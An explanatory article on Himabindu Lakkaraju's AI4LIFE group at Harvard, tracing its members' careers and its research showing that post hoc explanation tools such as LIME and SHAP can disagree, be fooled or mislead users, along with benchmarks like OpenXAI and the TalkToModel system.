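# Himabindu Lakkaraju's research group: its members, its findings and its influence on explainable AI

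## What is the AI4LIFE group, and where have its members gone?

Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard University, leads the AI4LIFE research group. The group works on trustworthy machine learning, which includes fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability, the study of how people can understand what a model is doing. It is best known for a series of papers, starting in 2020, that tested popular tools for explaining machine learning models and found them unreliable. In one of the first, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race while two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, attributed the models' predictions to harmless features. A later study by Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues found that such tools often give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

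### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a machine learning model to decide on loans, and a rejected applicant asks why. The model may combine hundreds of inputs in millions of arithmetical steps, and even its builders can't find the reason by reading through them. The bank can respond with a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to analyze the finished model, without changing it, and explain the prediction. Most of AI4LIFE's early work dealt with feature attributions, explanations that score how much each input feature contributed.

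Suppose the applicant has a modest income and large debts. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 30 percent, and the bank refuses the loan because it requires at least 50.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, starts by inventing a large number of near-copies of her, with a little more income here and a little less debt there. It runs every copy through the bank's model and records the output. Then it fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. If $f$ is the bank's model, $g$ the simple one and $\pi(z)$ the weight of copy $z$, LIME looks for the $g$ that makes

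$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

small while using only a few features. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. If the predicted chance falls by two points for each extra $1,000 of debt and rises by half a point for each extra $1,000 of income, then debt matters more, dollar for dollar. This holds only in her neighbourhood. For a much richer applicant the same model may respond to debt quite differently.

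SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a prediction among the model's input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the model gives applicants an average chance of 60 percent but gives one applicant 30 percent, and SHAP has to divide the 30-point difference between her income and her debts. If it fixes only her income and fills in the debts from other applicants, the average drops to 50. If it fixes only her debts, the average drops to 45. With both fixed, it is 30. So when income is fixed first, income lowers her chance by 10 points and debt by 20. When debt is fixed first, each lowers it by 15. SHAP averages over the two orders and attributes 12.5 points to income and 17.5 to debt, which add up to 30. With ten features there are more than 3.6 million orders, so the software usually approximates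 the average.

Both methods get their numbers by feeding the model people who do not exist. The group's best-known attack depends on this.

Neither method guarantees that its numbers describe what the model did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible if it convinces people. If the bank's model marked the applicant down for her postcode, "too much debt" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. She might spend two years paying off her debts and be refused again.

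A bank can also avoid the problem by using an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. Such a model could consist of one or more rules like "Refuse if debts exceed half of yearly income and the applicant has held the job for less than a year." The rules themselves determine the decision, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. The usual objection is that simple models predict less accurately. Researchers have long argued about how often this is true, and Lakkaraju has worked on both sides of the argument.

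### From rule sets to a research group

According to Lakkaraju's CV of late 2025, she arrived at Stanford in 2012, after a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Science and two years at IBM Research, and finished her doctorate in computer science in 2018. Her research started with models that people can read. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), which she wrote with Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec, describes a way to learn a model made of separate if-then rules. A reader can take any of these rules by itself, whereas in an ordinary rule list each rule applies only when none of the earlier ones does, so the reader has to keep the whole list in mind. The learning procedure rewards accuracy, few rules, short rules and little overlap between rules.

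A year later she published a method for learning treatment rules with Cynthia Rudin, who has since become probably the best-known critic of post hoc explanation. The method also accounts for the cost of gathering each piece of information, and the two applied it to bail. Lakkaraju also worked with the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Leskovec to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The comparison is difficult because a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on release only if a judge releases them.

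Lakkaraju then began using rules to approximate an opaque model's decisions instead of making the decisions with them, in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019), written with Ece Kamar, Rich Caruana and Leskovec. So she had built post hoc explanations before her group started showing how other people's could fail, and she kept building them afterwards. Even when the group's criticism sounds like a case for abandoning such explanations, it came from people with a stake in making them work.

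Lakkaraju joined Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2018 and became an assistant professor in January 2020. Her web page describes a single assistant professorship with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. But the engineering school's directory entry, Harvard SEAS's *Hima Lakkaraju*, lists her as an assistant professor at the Business School and an "affiliate" in computer science, so the Business School appears to be her main home. Hamilton, a doctoral student there whom Lakkaraju and Iavor Bojinov advise, places AI4LIFE within Harvard's D^3 Initiative.

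Lakkaraju is also a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google, alongside her Harvard professorship, according to the speaker biography for her talk *On the Statistical Foundations of Auditing and Accountability in Modern ML Systems*, given at the Network Science Institute on February 27, 2026. Her CV from a few months earlier doesn't list the Google job, perhaps because the job was new or the CV was out of date. Google also gave the group a $600,000 research award that ran from 2020 to 2024. It was among the group's largest grants, along with one of the same size from the D^3 Institute and a National Science Foundation career award of about $550,000.

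The talk gives a fair idea of what Lakkaraju works on now. Half of it was about training. Developers build modern models in stages, and when a model misbehaves, they want to know which stage caused it. Lakkaraju presented a way to estimate what the model would have done if a given stage had been skipped, without retraining it. The other half of the talk returned to feature attributions and how uncertain they are.

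Teaching has been a large part of the group's public work. Lakkaraju has taught a course called Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Harvard's computer science department since 2019, when she was still a postdoc. Her CV describes it as the first full course on the subject anywhere, which is hard to check but plausible for 2019. In 2022 she gave a shorter version at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and the recordings had passed 90,000 views on YouTube when she last updated her web page, apparently in late 2024. She has also presented the material in tutorials at the main machine learning conferences, including a 2021 tutorial subtitled "When Not to Trust Your Explanations".

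In 2020 Lakkaraju co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, which collects learning resources for newcomers, promotes the work of researchers from underrepresented groups, and tries to bring together people who had been working separately on fairness, privacy and explanation. A sister project, the Regulatable ML Initiative, deals with the gap between what regulators ask of AI systems and what researchers know how to deliver. It ran workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 and 2024.

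### Where the members went

In late 2025 Lakkaraju listed eleven current advisees: three postdocs, seven doctoral students and a master's student. She also listed 23 former advisees and interns and the next position each took. Fourteen went to universities, mostly as doctoral students or young faculty, and nine to companies. Among the former undergraduates, Emily Jia, a co-author of the attack on LIME and SHAP, became a data scientist at the design software company Figma, and Alexis Ross and Isha Puri went to MIT for doctorates.

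Slack, the member most closely tied to the group's early reputation, did a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, from 2019 to 2023 and was never a Harvard student. Sameer Singh advised Slack at Irvine, and Lakkaraju advised remotely. Singh is one of LIME's three inventors and also co-wrote the paper that showed how to fool it. Before finishing the dissertation, *Robust Interactions With Machine Learning Models*, Slack also worked on manipulating explanations, on measuring their uncertainty, and on TalkToModel, a system that lets people question a model in conversation.

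After that, Slack changed research topics. According to a 2024 CV, Slack joined Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, as a research engineer in 2023 and became a research scientist in 2024. Slack's work there covered training language models from human ratings, the models' use of software tools, and detecting machine-written text. In late 2025, Lakkaraju listed Slack as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. This is Slack's latest known post, though she is the only source for it. She also listed Sree Harsha Tanneru, a former master's student who led some of the group's first studies of language models' explanations, as a research engineer at Google DeepMind.

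Krishna, a Harvard doctoral student whom Finale Doshi-Velez also advised, was joint first author of the disagreement study with Han. Krishna then studied language models, including whether repeated prompting makes their answers more truthful and whether training on human preferences makes the models more trustworthy. By late 2025 Krishna was a research scientist at Amazon, working on model safety. Han also finished a doctorate at Harvard, led the development of a medical safety test for language models, and by late 2025 was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Medical School.

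Suraj Srinivas came to the group as a postdoc after a doctorate in Switzerland with François Fleuret and supplied much of its mathematics, including work on why some models have cleaner gradients (the sensitivities of the output to each input) than others. Srinivas now works in industry, in a job that has little to do with explanation. On an undated web page, Srinivas describes work on computer vision for autonomous driving at Bosch Research in Sunnyvale, California, and Lakkaraju named the same employer in late 2025. But Srinivas has stayed interested in explanation, and in 2026 co-wrote *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues) with Lakkaraju and two of her students. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active features that people can try to label, and much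 recent interpretability research relies on it.

Three former postdocs now run their own research at universities. Chirag Agarwal has stayed closest to the group's original subject. Agarwal published with Lakkaraju from 2021, at first on the theory of attributions and on graph neural networks, then as first author of OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods. In August 2024 Agarwal became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia and now leads the Aikyam Lab. Agarwal's motto on the lab's front page is "An unexplainable system is an unauditable system." The lab studies explainability alongside safety, alignment and reasoning across languages, and nearly all of its recent papers concern language models or systems that combine text and images. One of them, which the IUI conference on user interfaces accepted in December 2025, continues the work on explainability with interactive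 displays that help people check a language model's reasoning.

Martin Pawelczyk has kept less of the group's focus on explainability. The University of Vienna's page *Pawelczyk, Martin* lists a research fellowship at Harvard from 2021 to 2023, during a doctorate at Tübingen, and a Harvard postdoc from 2023 to 2025. Lakkaraju and Seth Neel advised the postdoc. Pawelczyk's early papers were on algorithmic recourse, which tells a refused loan applicant, for example, what to change to get a different decision. Pawelczyk then worked on privacy, since such advice can leak information about people in the training data, and later on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. Since February 2026 Pawelczyk has been a tenure-track professor in Vienna. Lakkaraju's CV, a few months older, still lists Pawelczyk at Harvard. Pawelczyk's personal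 page includes interpretability among four research questions, but the overall goal stated there is to understand how data shapes a model's behaviour and to choose the data accordingly.

As a postdoc, Jiaqi Ma worked with Krishna on the conflict between one person's right to an explanation and another's right to have their data deleted. By late 2025, Ma was an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

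Usha Bhalla appears to still be a doctoral student at Harvard, and is described as one on an undated page, Kempner Institute's *Usha Bhalla*. Bhalla began the doctorate in 2022, with Lakkaraju and the visualisation researcher Hanspeter Pfister as advisers, and holds a graduate fellowship from the Kempner Institute, which is part of Harvard. Bhalla's early papers tried to close the gap between post hoc attributions and inherently interpretable models. Later ones examined what happens inside a network, starting with SpLiCE, a method that breaks down an image-and-text model's internal representations into concepts with ordinary names.

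This later interest has led Bhalla to Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) reported in April that sparse autoencoders tend to scatter a continuous concept such as temperature over many partial features. Bhalla listed both Goodfire and Harvard as affiliations on the paper. Goodfire's *Research* page has a more popular account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, dated May 21, 2026, again with Bhalla's name first. In June, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to inspect the examples of good and bad answers that developers use to shape a language model's behaviour, and to see before training what the model is likely to learn from them. Bhalla is one of its core contributors. These sources don't show whether Bhalla's role at Goodfire is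 an internship, a part-time post or a job to follow the doctorate, and the April paper is the last clear sign of Bhalla's place at Harvard.

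## What did the group find wrong with explanations of machine learning models?

A bank analyst who uses both LIME and SHAP to explain why a model refused a loan may get different reasons from each. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens and what people do about it.

The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods daily at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so these figures apply to heavy users, not data scientists in general.

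The interviewees mostly ignored the scores themselves. All but one said that numbers from different methods can't be compared, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked at which features ranked highest (21 of 25), whether each feature pushed the prediction up or down (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the model given the first explanation but not the second.

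### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the $k$ features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. If $T_k(A)$ is the set of top features in explanation $A$, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. Each measure divides its count by $k$, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

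Suppose a model rates an applicant as likely to default, and two methods list these top three features, with a plus sign where the feature raised the predicted risk:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (−) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (+) | age (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | debt (+) |

The same three features appear in both explanations, so feature agreement is 1. Only income has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Debt and age have the same sign in both, but income doesn't, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature has both the same rank and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.

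The other two measures compare how the two methods order the features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, which is 2/3 here. The last measure is the standard Spearman rank correlation, which is 0.5 here.

Rank agreement is a strict measure. If method B put postcode first and then listed A's features in A's order, every shared feature would rank one place lower and the score would be 0. The study's 2024 journal version also describes a more lenient variant that gives partial credit for near misses.

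The researchers applied the measures to six methods. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way of approximating SHAP. The other four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each input. Vanilla Gradients reports the gradient itself, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients does the same with an average gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. The four datasets covered criminal defendants (COMPAS), German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. The number of predictive models is given as six in the journal version and eight in an earlier version, but the 84 and 86 percent figures are the same in both.

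The explanation methods disagreed most on text. Among the top eleven words of a news sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Even Vanilla Gradients and Gradient × Input, one of the better-matched pairs, shared only 61 percent of their top words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on photographs, where the features were a few large segments of each picture, with feature agreement of 0.95, rank agreement of 0.85 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods' rankings were closer to opposite than to identical.

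COMPAS has only seven features, so two random rankings would share about 71 percent of their top five, and a feature agreement of 0.7 there is about what chance would give. The news sentences average about 44 words, so two random rankings would have a feature agreement of 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. A rank agreement just under 0.1 would therefore be low but still several times better than chance.

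Disagreement was stronger on the German loan data, which has twenty features, than on COMPAS. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. They also note that more features allow more rankings.

### How people choose

In a separate online study, 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, each looked at five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two methods' rankings matched best. Even so, in 68 percent of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

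When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in only 7 percent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as a sounder theory or a more recent paper. In another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition, and in 23 percent they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants answered "It depends" in 38 percent of cases, sometimes because they wanted more information and sometimes because they had no idea.

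The best-known result from this part of the study, that 86 percent of online participants used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, is based on only 14 people. Nineteen participants answered questions about their own work, and 14 of them said they encountered disagreement there. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle the matter, and the other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The first two groups make up 12 of the 14, or 86 percent, but the introduction to the journal version wrongly gives that figure as a share of all the online participants. The finding is still believable despite the small sample, since the reasons people gave for their choices also support it.

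### Could it be noise?

LIME's near-copies of an applicant are random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, dealt with this by giving each feature score a margin of error. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the model's output on a copy $z$ as

$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right),$$

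where $\phi$ holds the feature scores, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear fit and $\pi(z)$ is the copy's weight, as in LIME. The fit has to be tight close to the applicant and may be looser further away. Starting from almost no assumptions about $\phi$ and $\sigma$, the method updates on the copies and ends with a range of likely values for each score. The centre of the range is the score that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would have given with the same copies and weights.

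To test the ranges, the researchers computed 95 percent intervals from 100 copies and checked whether they contained the scores from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained them 91 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, and BayesSHAP's 88 to 98 percent.

Researchers can also use the intervals to estimate how many copies an explanation needs. The number grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, so halving the width takes about four times as many copies. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the number ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the picture and the precision, so any fixed default seems arbitrary. A second technique queries the model on the copies whose outputs the current fit predicts least confidently. On pictures of French bulldogs, explanations stabilized within a couple of hundred queries with this technique, compared with more than 1,000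 with random copies.

Slack and colleagues also measured stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53 percent more stable than LIME and SHAP, though BayesSHAP made no significant difference on the German loan data. The researchers also showed 31 people handwritten digits, covering the parts that either BayesLIME or LIME had marked as important. People misread 30.7 percent of the digits with BayesLIME's parts covered and 25.7 percent with LIME's covered, so the parts BayesLIME marked were somewhat more informative.

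But the "true" scores in the interval test were the ones the same method gives with far more copies. A narrow interval means that more copies are unlikely to change LIME's scores much, but those scores may still be unfaithful to the model. If the model's output curves sharply around the applicant, a linear fit will describe it badly however many copies are used. Slack and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

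Sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement in the 2022 study, where the methods converged on different answers. Krishna and colleagues either ran each sampling method until more samples stopped changing the result, or used many more samples than earlier work recommended.

### Eight methods as one

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason. They prove that eight popular methods, including all six from the disagreement study, do the same thing: they replace the model $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a simpler model $g$, by solving

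$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the class of simple models, in practice linear ones. The neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$ determines how the method varies the input, with $\xi$ as one random variation, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$. The methods differ only in the last two:

| Method | How it varies the input | What it matches |
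|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | scales it by a factor that approaches 1 | gradients |
| LIME | switches features off, favouring copies close to the original | outputs |
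| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with weights from the Shapley value | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | changes in output |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME for continuous features. LIME here refers to the version that sets features to zero instead of slightly raising or lowering them.

This explains a pattern in the disagreement study. On the COMPAS data, Vanilla Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The first pair adds noise to the input, while the second scales the input.

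The difference shows up even in a model simple enough to read. Suppose a bank scores applicants as 3 × income − 2 × debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and an applicant earns $20,000 and owes $50,000. Vanilla Gradients gives income a 3 and debt a −2, so it ranks income first. Gradient × Input gives income a 6 and debt a −10, so it ranks debt first. Rank agreement is 0, though neither method has made a mistake. Vanilla Gradients gives the effect on the score of another $10,000 of income or debt, while Gradient × Input gives how much each contributed to this applicant's score.

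Han and colleagues then prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $\ell(f,g;x)$ be the error of $g$ at input $x$, and let

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ell(f,g;x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs. Take any explanation $g^*$ whose error stays below some small $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood of $x_0$. The theorem states that $x_0$ has another neighbourhood where the largest error of $g^*$ is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

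The proof uses as the new neighbourhood the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. The largest error on this line is therefore the largest error of $g^*$ anywhere, and by definition no simple model has a largest error below $d(f,\mathcal G)$. The proof requires that the loss be zero only when the two models match throughout the neighbourhood, but $f$ can take any form. If $f$ itself belongs to $\mathcal G$, the proof does not rule out an explanation that is right everywhere, because $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is then zero.

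The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may include an input very different from the applicant's, and the result concerns the largest error there, not the average. One method could still outperform another in every neighbourhood that matters to a bank.

In a more practical experiment from the same paper, Han and colleagues used each method to explain 100 of a neural network's life expectancy predictions. They then disturbed the features that the method had ranked as unimportant, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, the methods that scale the input or switch features off did best. When they added random noise instead, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The designer of a test can therefore determine which method does best by choosing how to disturb the input.

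Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by a rule they call model recovery, under which a method should be able to return the model being explained if that model is already simple. For continuous features such as income, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and C-LIME pass. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, but a small change to the loss fixes this. For yes-or-no features, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion are suitable. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, so the user would have to design a new one. When choosing among suitable methods, the user must still decide which neighbourhood fits the case.

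By this rule, an analyst with a table of incomes and debts should avoid standard LIME and KernelSHAP, although participants gave "good for tabular data" as one of their main reasons for choosing them. But the rule reflects a preference for recovering the model's coefficients, so a method that correctly reports how much each feature contributed to a score fails.

### Are the methods answering different questions?

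The loan example suggests an objection to the idea of a disagreement problem. If one method measures how the score responds to a change and another measures contributions, their results conflict no more than a car's speed conflicts with the distance it has travelled. One participant in the online study made nearly this point, saying that the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with some baseline or "the immediate local behavior". Han and colleagues accept it too, since in their account two explanations can each be accurate in their own neighbourhood and still disagree.

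The objection applies to much of the measured disagreement, particularly between the two groups of gradient methods. The agreement scores can't distinguish this kind of difference from an error, so a low score doesn't show that either explanation is wrong.

It helps the person reading the explanation less. If the applicant with the $50,000 debt wants to know what pulled her score down, she needs the contributions. If she wants to know whether to earn more or owe less, she needs the coefficients, which show that earning another $10,000 would help her more. She can't tell from a chart labelled "feature importance" which of the two it shows. Few of the data scientists in the online study, who knew far more than she does, worked out what a method measured before choosing it.

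An explanation that correctly answers a narrow question may also support very few conclusions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local post-hoc explanation reveals nothing about a model's decision function unless something else is known, such as that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. If so, the bank would have to supply more than the explanation even if every method produced the same one.

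### When an explanation looks right

People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition are judging it by its plausibility, and the group had already tested what can happen when they do. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. When asked which facts a model should use to judge whether a defendant is risky to release, the students ranked earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court highest, and they wanted race and gender left out.

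The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. It was a readable set of rules, so they could show some students the model itself and others only an explanation of it. They randomly assigned 41 students to see one or the other, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
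|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two desired facts | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the two desired facts but without race and gender | 88% |

All three explanations reproduced between 97 and 99 percent of the model's decisions, so all of them would have passed a check for matching outputs. Other features can correlate with race closely enough to predict the model's decisions, even when the model is using race itself. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but this made little visible difference. The students' written reasons were mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

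With about ten students in each group, the difference between 70 and 88 percent could easily be chance, but the drop to around 10 percent when race and gender were visible is too large to dismiss. That drop also counts in favour of explanations, since the explanation that revealed race and gender deterred students about as much as the model itself did.

The students had seen explanations designed to mislead, but the attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that standard tools can also make a discriminatory model look harmless. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably open to the same attack if they vary inputs as LIME and SHAP do.

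Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a possible remedy on the six students left over from the main test. These students could explore the model through different explanations, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, a share close to that among students who saw the model itself, but six people are too few to show that the remedy works.

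## Did these findings change how explanations are tested and used?

An analyst with two conflicting explanations of a refused loan needs a way to test them. The group's main response was a public benchmark. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) combined seven real datasets on credit, income, health and crime with a generator of artificial data. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of the eight data sources, sixteen models in all, and ran the six explanation methods from the disagreement study on them. Public leaderboards show the scores, and other researchers can submit their own methods.

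OpenXAI has eleven measures. Six are the agreement measures that the disagreement study used to compare explanations with each other. OpenXAI uses them to compare an explanation with a known right answer, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. Two measure faithfulness when the right answer is unknown. The other three measure stability by comparing the change in an explanation with the change in the input, the model's internal representation or the model's output. To test fairness, the researchers average the scores separately for two groups, such as men and women, and look for a gap.

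The artificial data avoids a problem in earlier benchmarks. If a researcher generates data in which only income and debt determine who repays, but postcode closely tracks income, a model trained on that data may use postcode instead. An explanation that names postcode would then describe the model correctly but would be scored as wrong. OpenXAI's generator makes the features independent of one another, so an accurate model has to use the intended ones.

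### Scoring an explanation

One of the two measures that need no right answer is the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 30 percent chance of repaying, and an explanation ranks debt as the most important feature. The test adds a little random noise to the debt, leaves everything else alone and asks the model again. If three noisy copies get 24, 33 and 36 percent, the prediction has moved by 6, 3 and 6 points, or 5 on average. A rival explanation ranks age first, and noise in the age gives 29, 30 and 32 percent, an average move of 1 point. The first explanation scores 0.05 and the second 0.01, so the first has found a feature that matters more to the model. In general,

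$$\mathrm{PGI}(x,k)=\mathbb E_{x'}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x')\bigr|,$$

where $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with noise in the explanation's top $k$ features. The researchers compute this for every $k$ and combine the results into one score. A companion measure disturbs the unimportant features, and there a small change is better.

These are some of the results for logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity borrowers:

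| Method | Feature agreement with the coefficients | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.039 |

Across all the datasets and models, Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did best on PGI. The methods ranked differently on stability. With logistic regression, Integrated Gradients was the most stable method, while SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP scored in about the same range as random numbers.

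The table mostly shows which methods recover the model's sensitivity to each feature, so it doesn't establish that SHAP is nearly worthless. SHAP and Gradient × Input report contributions, but the benchmark compares them with coefficients, so even a perfect account of the contributions would lose marks. Integrated Gradients probably avoids this problem because OpenXAI leaves out its usual multiplication by the feature's value. PGI also tends to favor sensitivity methods because it adds noise, and Han and colleagues had already found that Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad do best under noise.

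Other measures of faithfulness conflict too. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found two faithfulness measures whose rankings of explanation methods didn't correlate with those of any other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that discarding bad measures won't resolve such conflicts, because the requirement that an explanation match the model is incomplete until someone specifies what it means in a particular setting. If that is right, a bank can't choose a test until it decides whether its explanations should predict the effect of paying off a debt or account for the score the applicant got. OpenXAI at least reports its measures side by side, so readers can see where they conflict.

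### Sparing the user the choice

TalkToModel makes the choice for the user. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a model. A journal version followed in 2023. A doctor can ask how important body mass index is for patients over thirty, and then what would happen if it rose by ten. A language model translates each question into a short command, ordinary software runs it, and the system puts the result into prewritten sentences. Because the language model doesn't generate the answer, it can't make one up, but it can mistranslate the question. The best version produced exactly the right command for 64 to 77 percent of test questions, depending on the dataset.

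When a question requires feature scores, the system runs KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME with different neighbourhood sizes. It then adds noise to each explanation's top features, much as PGI does, and reports the explanation for which this changes the prediction most. If two are nearly tied, it chooses the more stable one.

The researchers tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the field. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model using it and five similar questions using a popular open-source dashboard.

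| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76 with TalkToModel. Seventy-three percent of the healthcare workers said they would rather use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54 percent of the machine learning group. One person in the machine learning group preferred to look at the data directly.

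These differences are large, but they concern how easily people can find a number. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer. The study didn't test whether the scores were faithful. Unless users ask for a particular method, they get one explanation and don't learn if another method disagreed.

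In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) changed the model instead. Their explanations come from a copy of an image model, retrained so that blanking out the irrelevant parts of a picture does not change its output. On chest X-rays where the researchers had planted a telltale patch of noise, the area the method highlighted had an overlap score of 0.82 with the patch, against 0.53 for the next best method. The copy matched at least 99.5 percent of the original's predictions on each of three datasets. But making the copy requires the full training data and access to the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

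### Training models until the explanations agree

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to find, and the weakest. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, cites the disagreement study as background but measures disagreement in its own way. Reusing the group's code or measures is stronger evidence. At the University of Michigan, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues reran the public code from "Fooling LIME and SHAP" for *SHLIME* (2025) and got nearly identical results. They also multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP scores, and the combination resisted the attack better than either method alone. They didn't build an attack aimed at the combination, so its advantage may not last.

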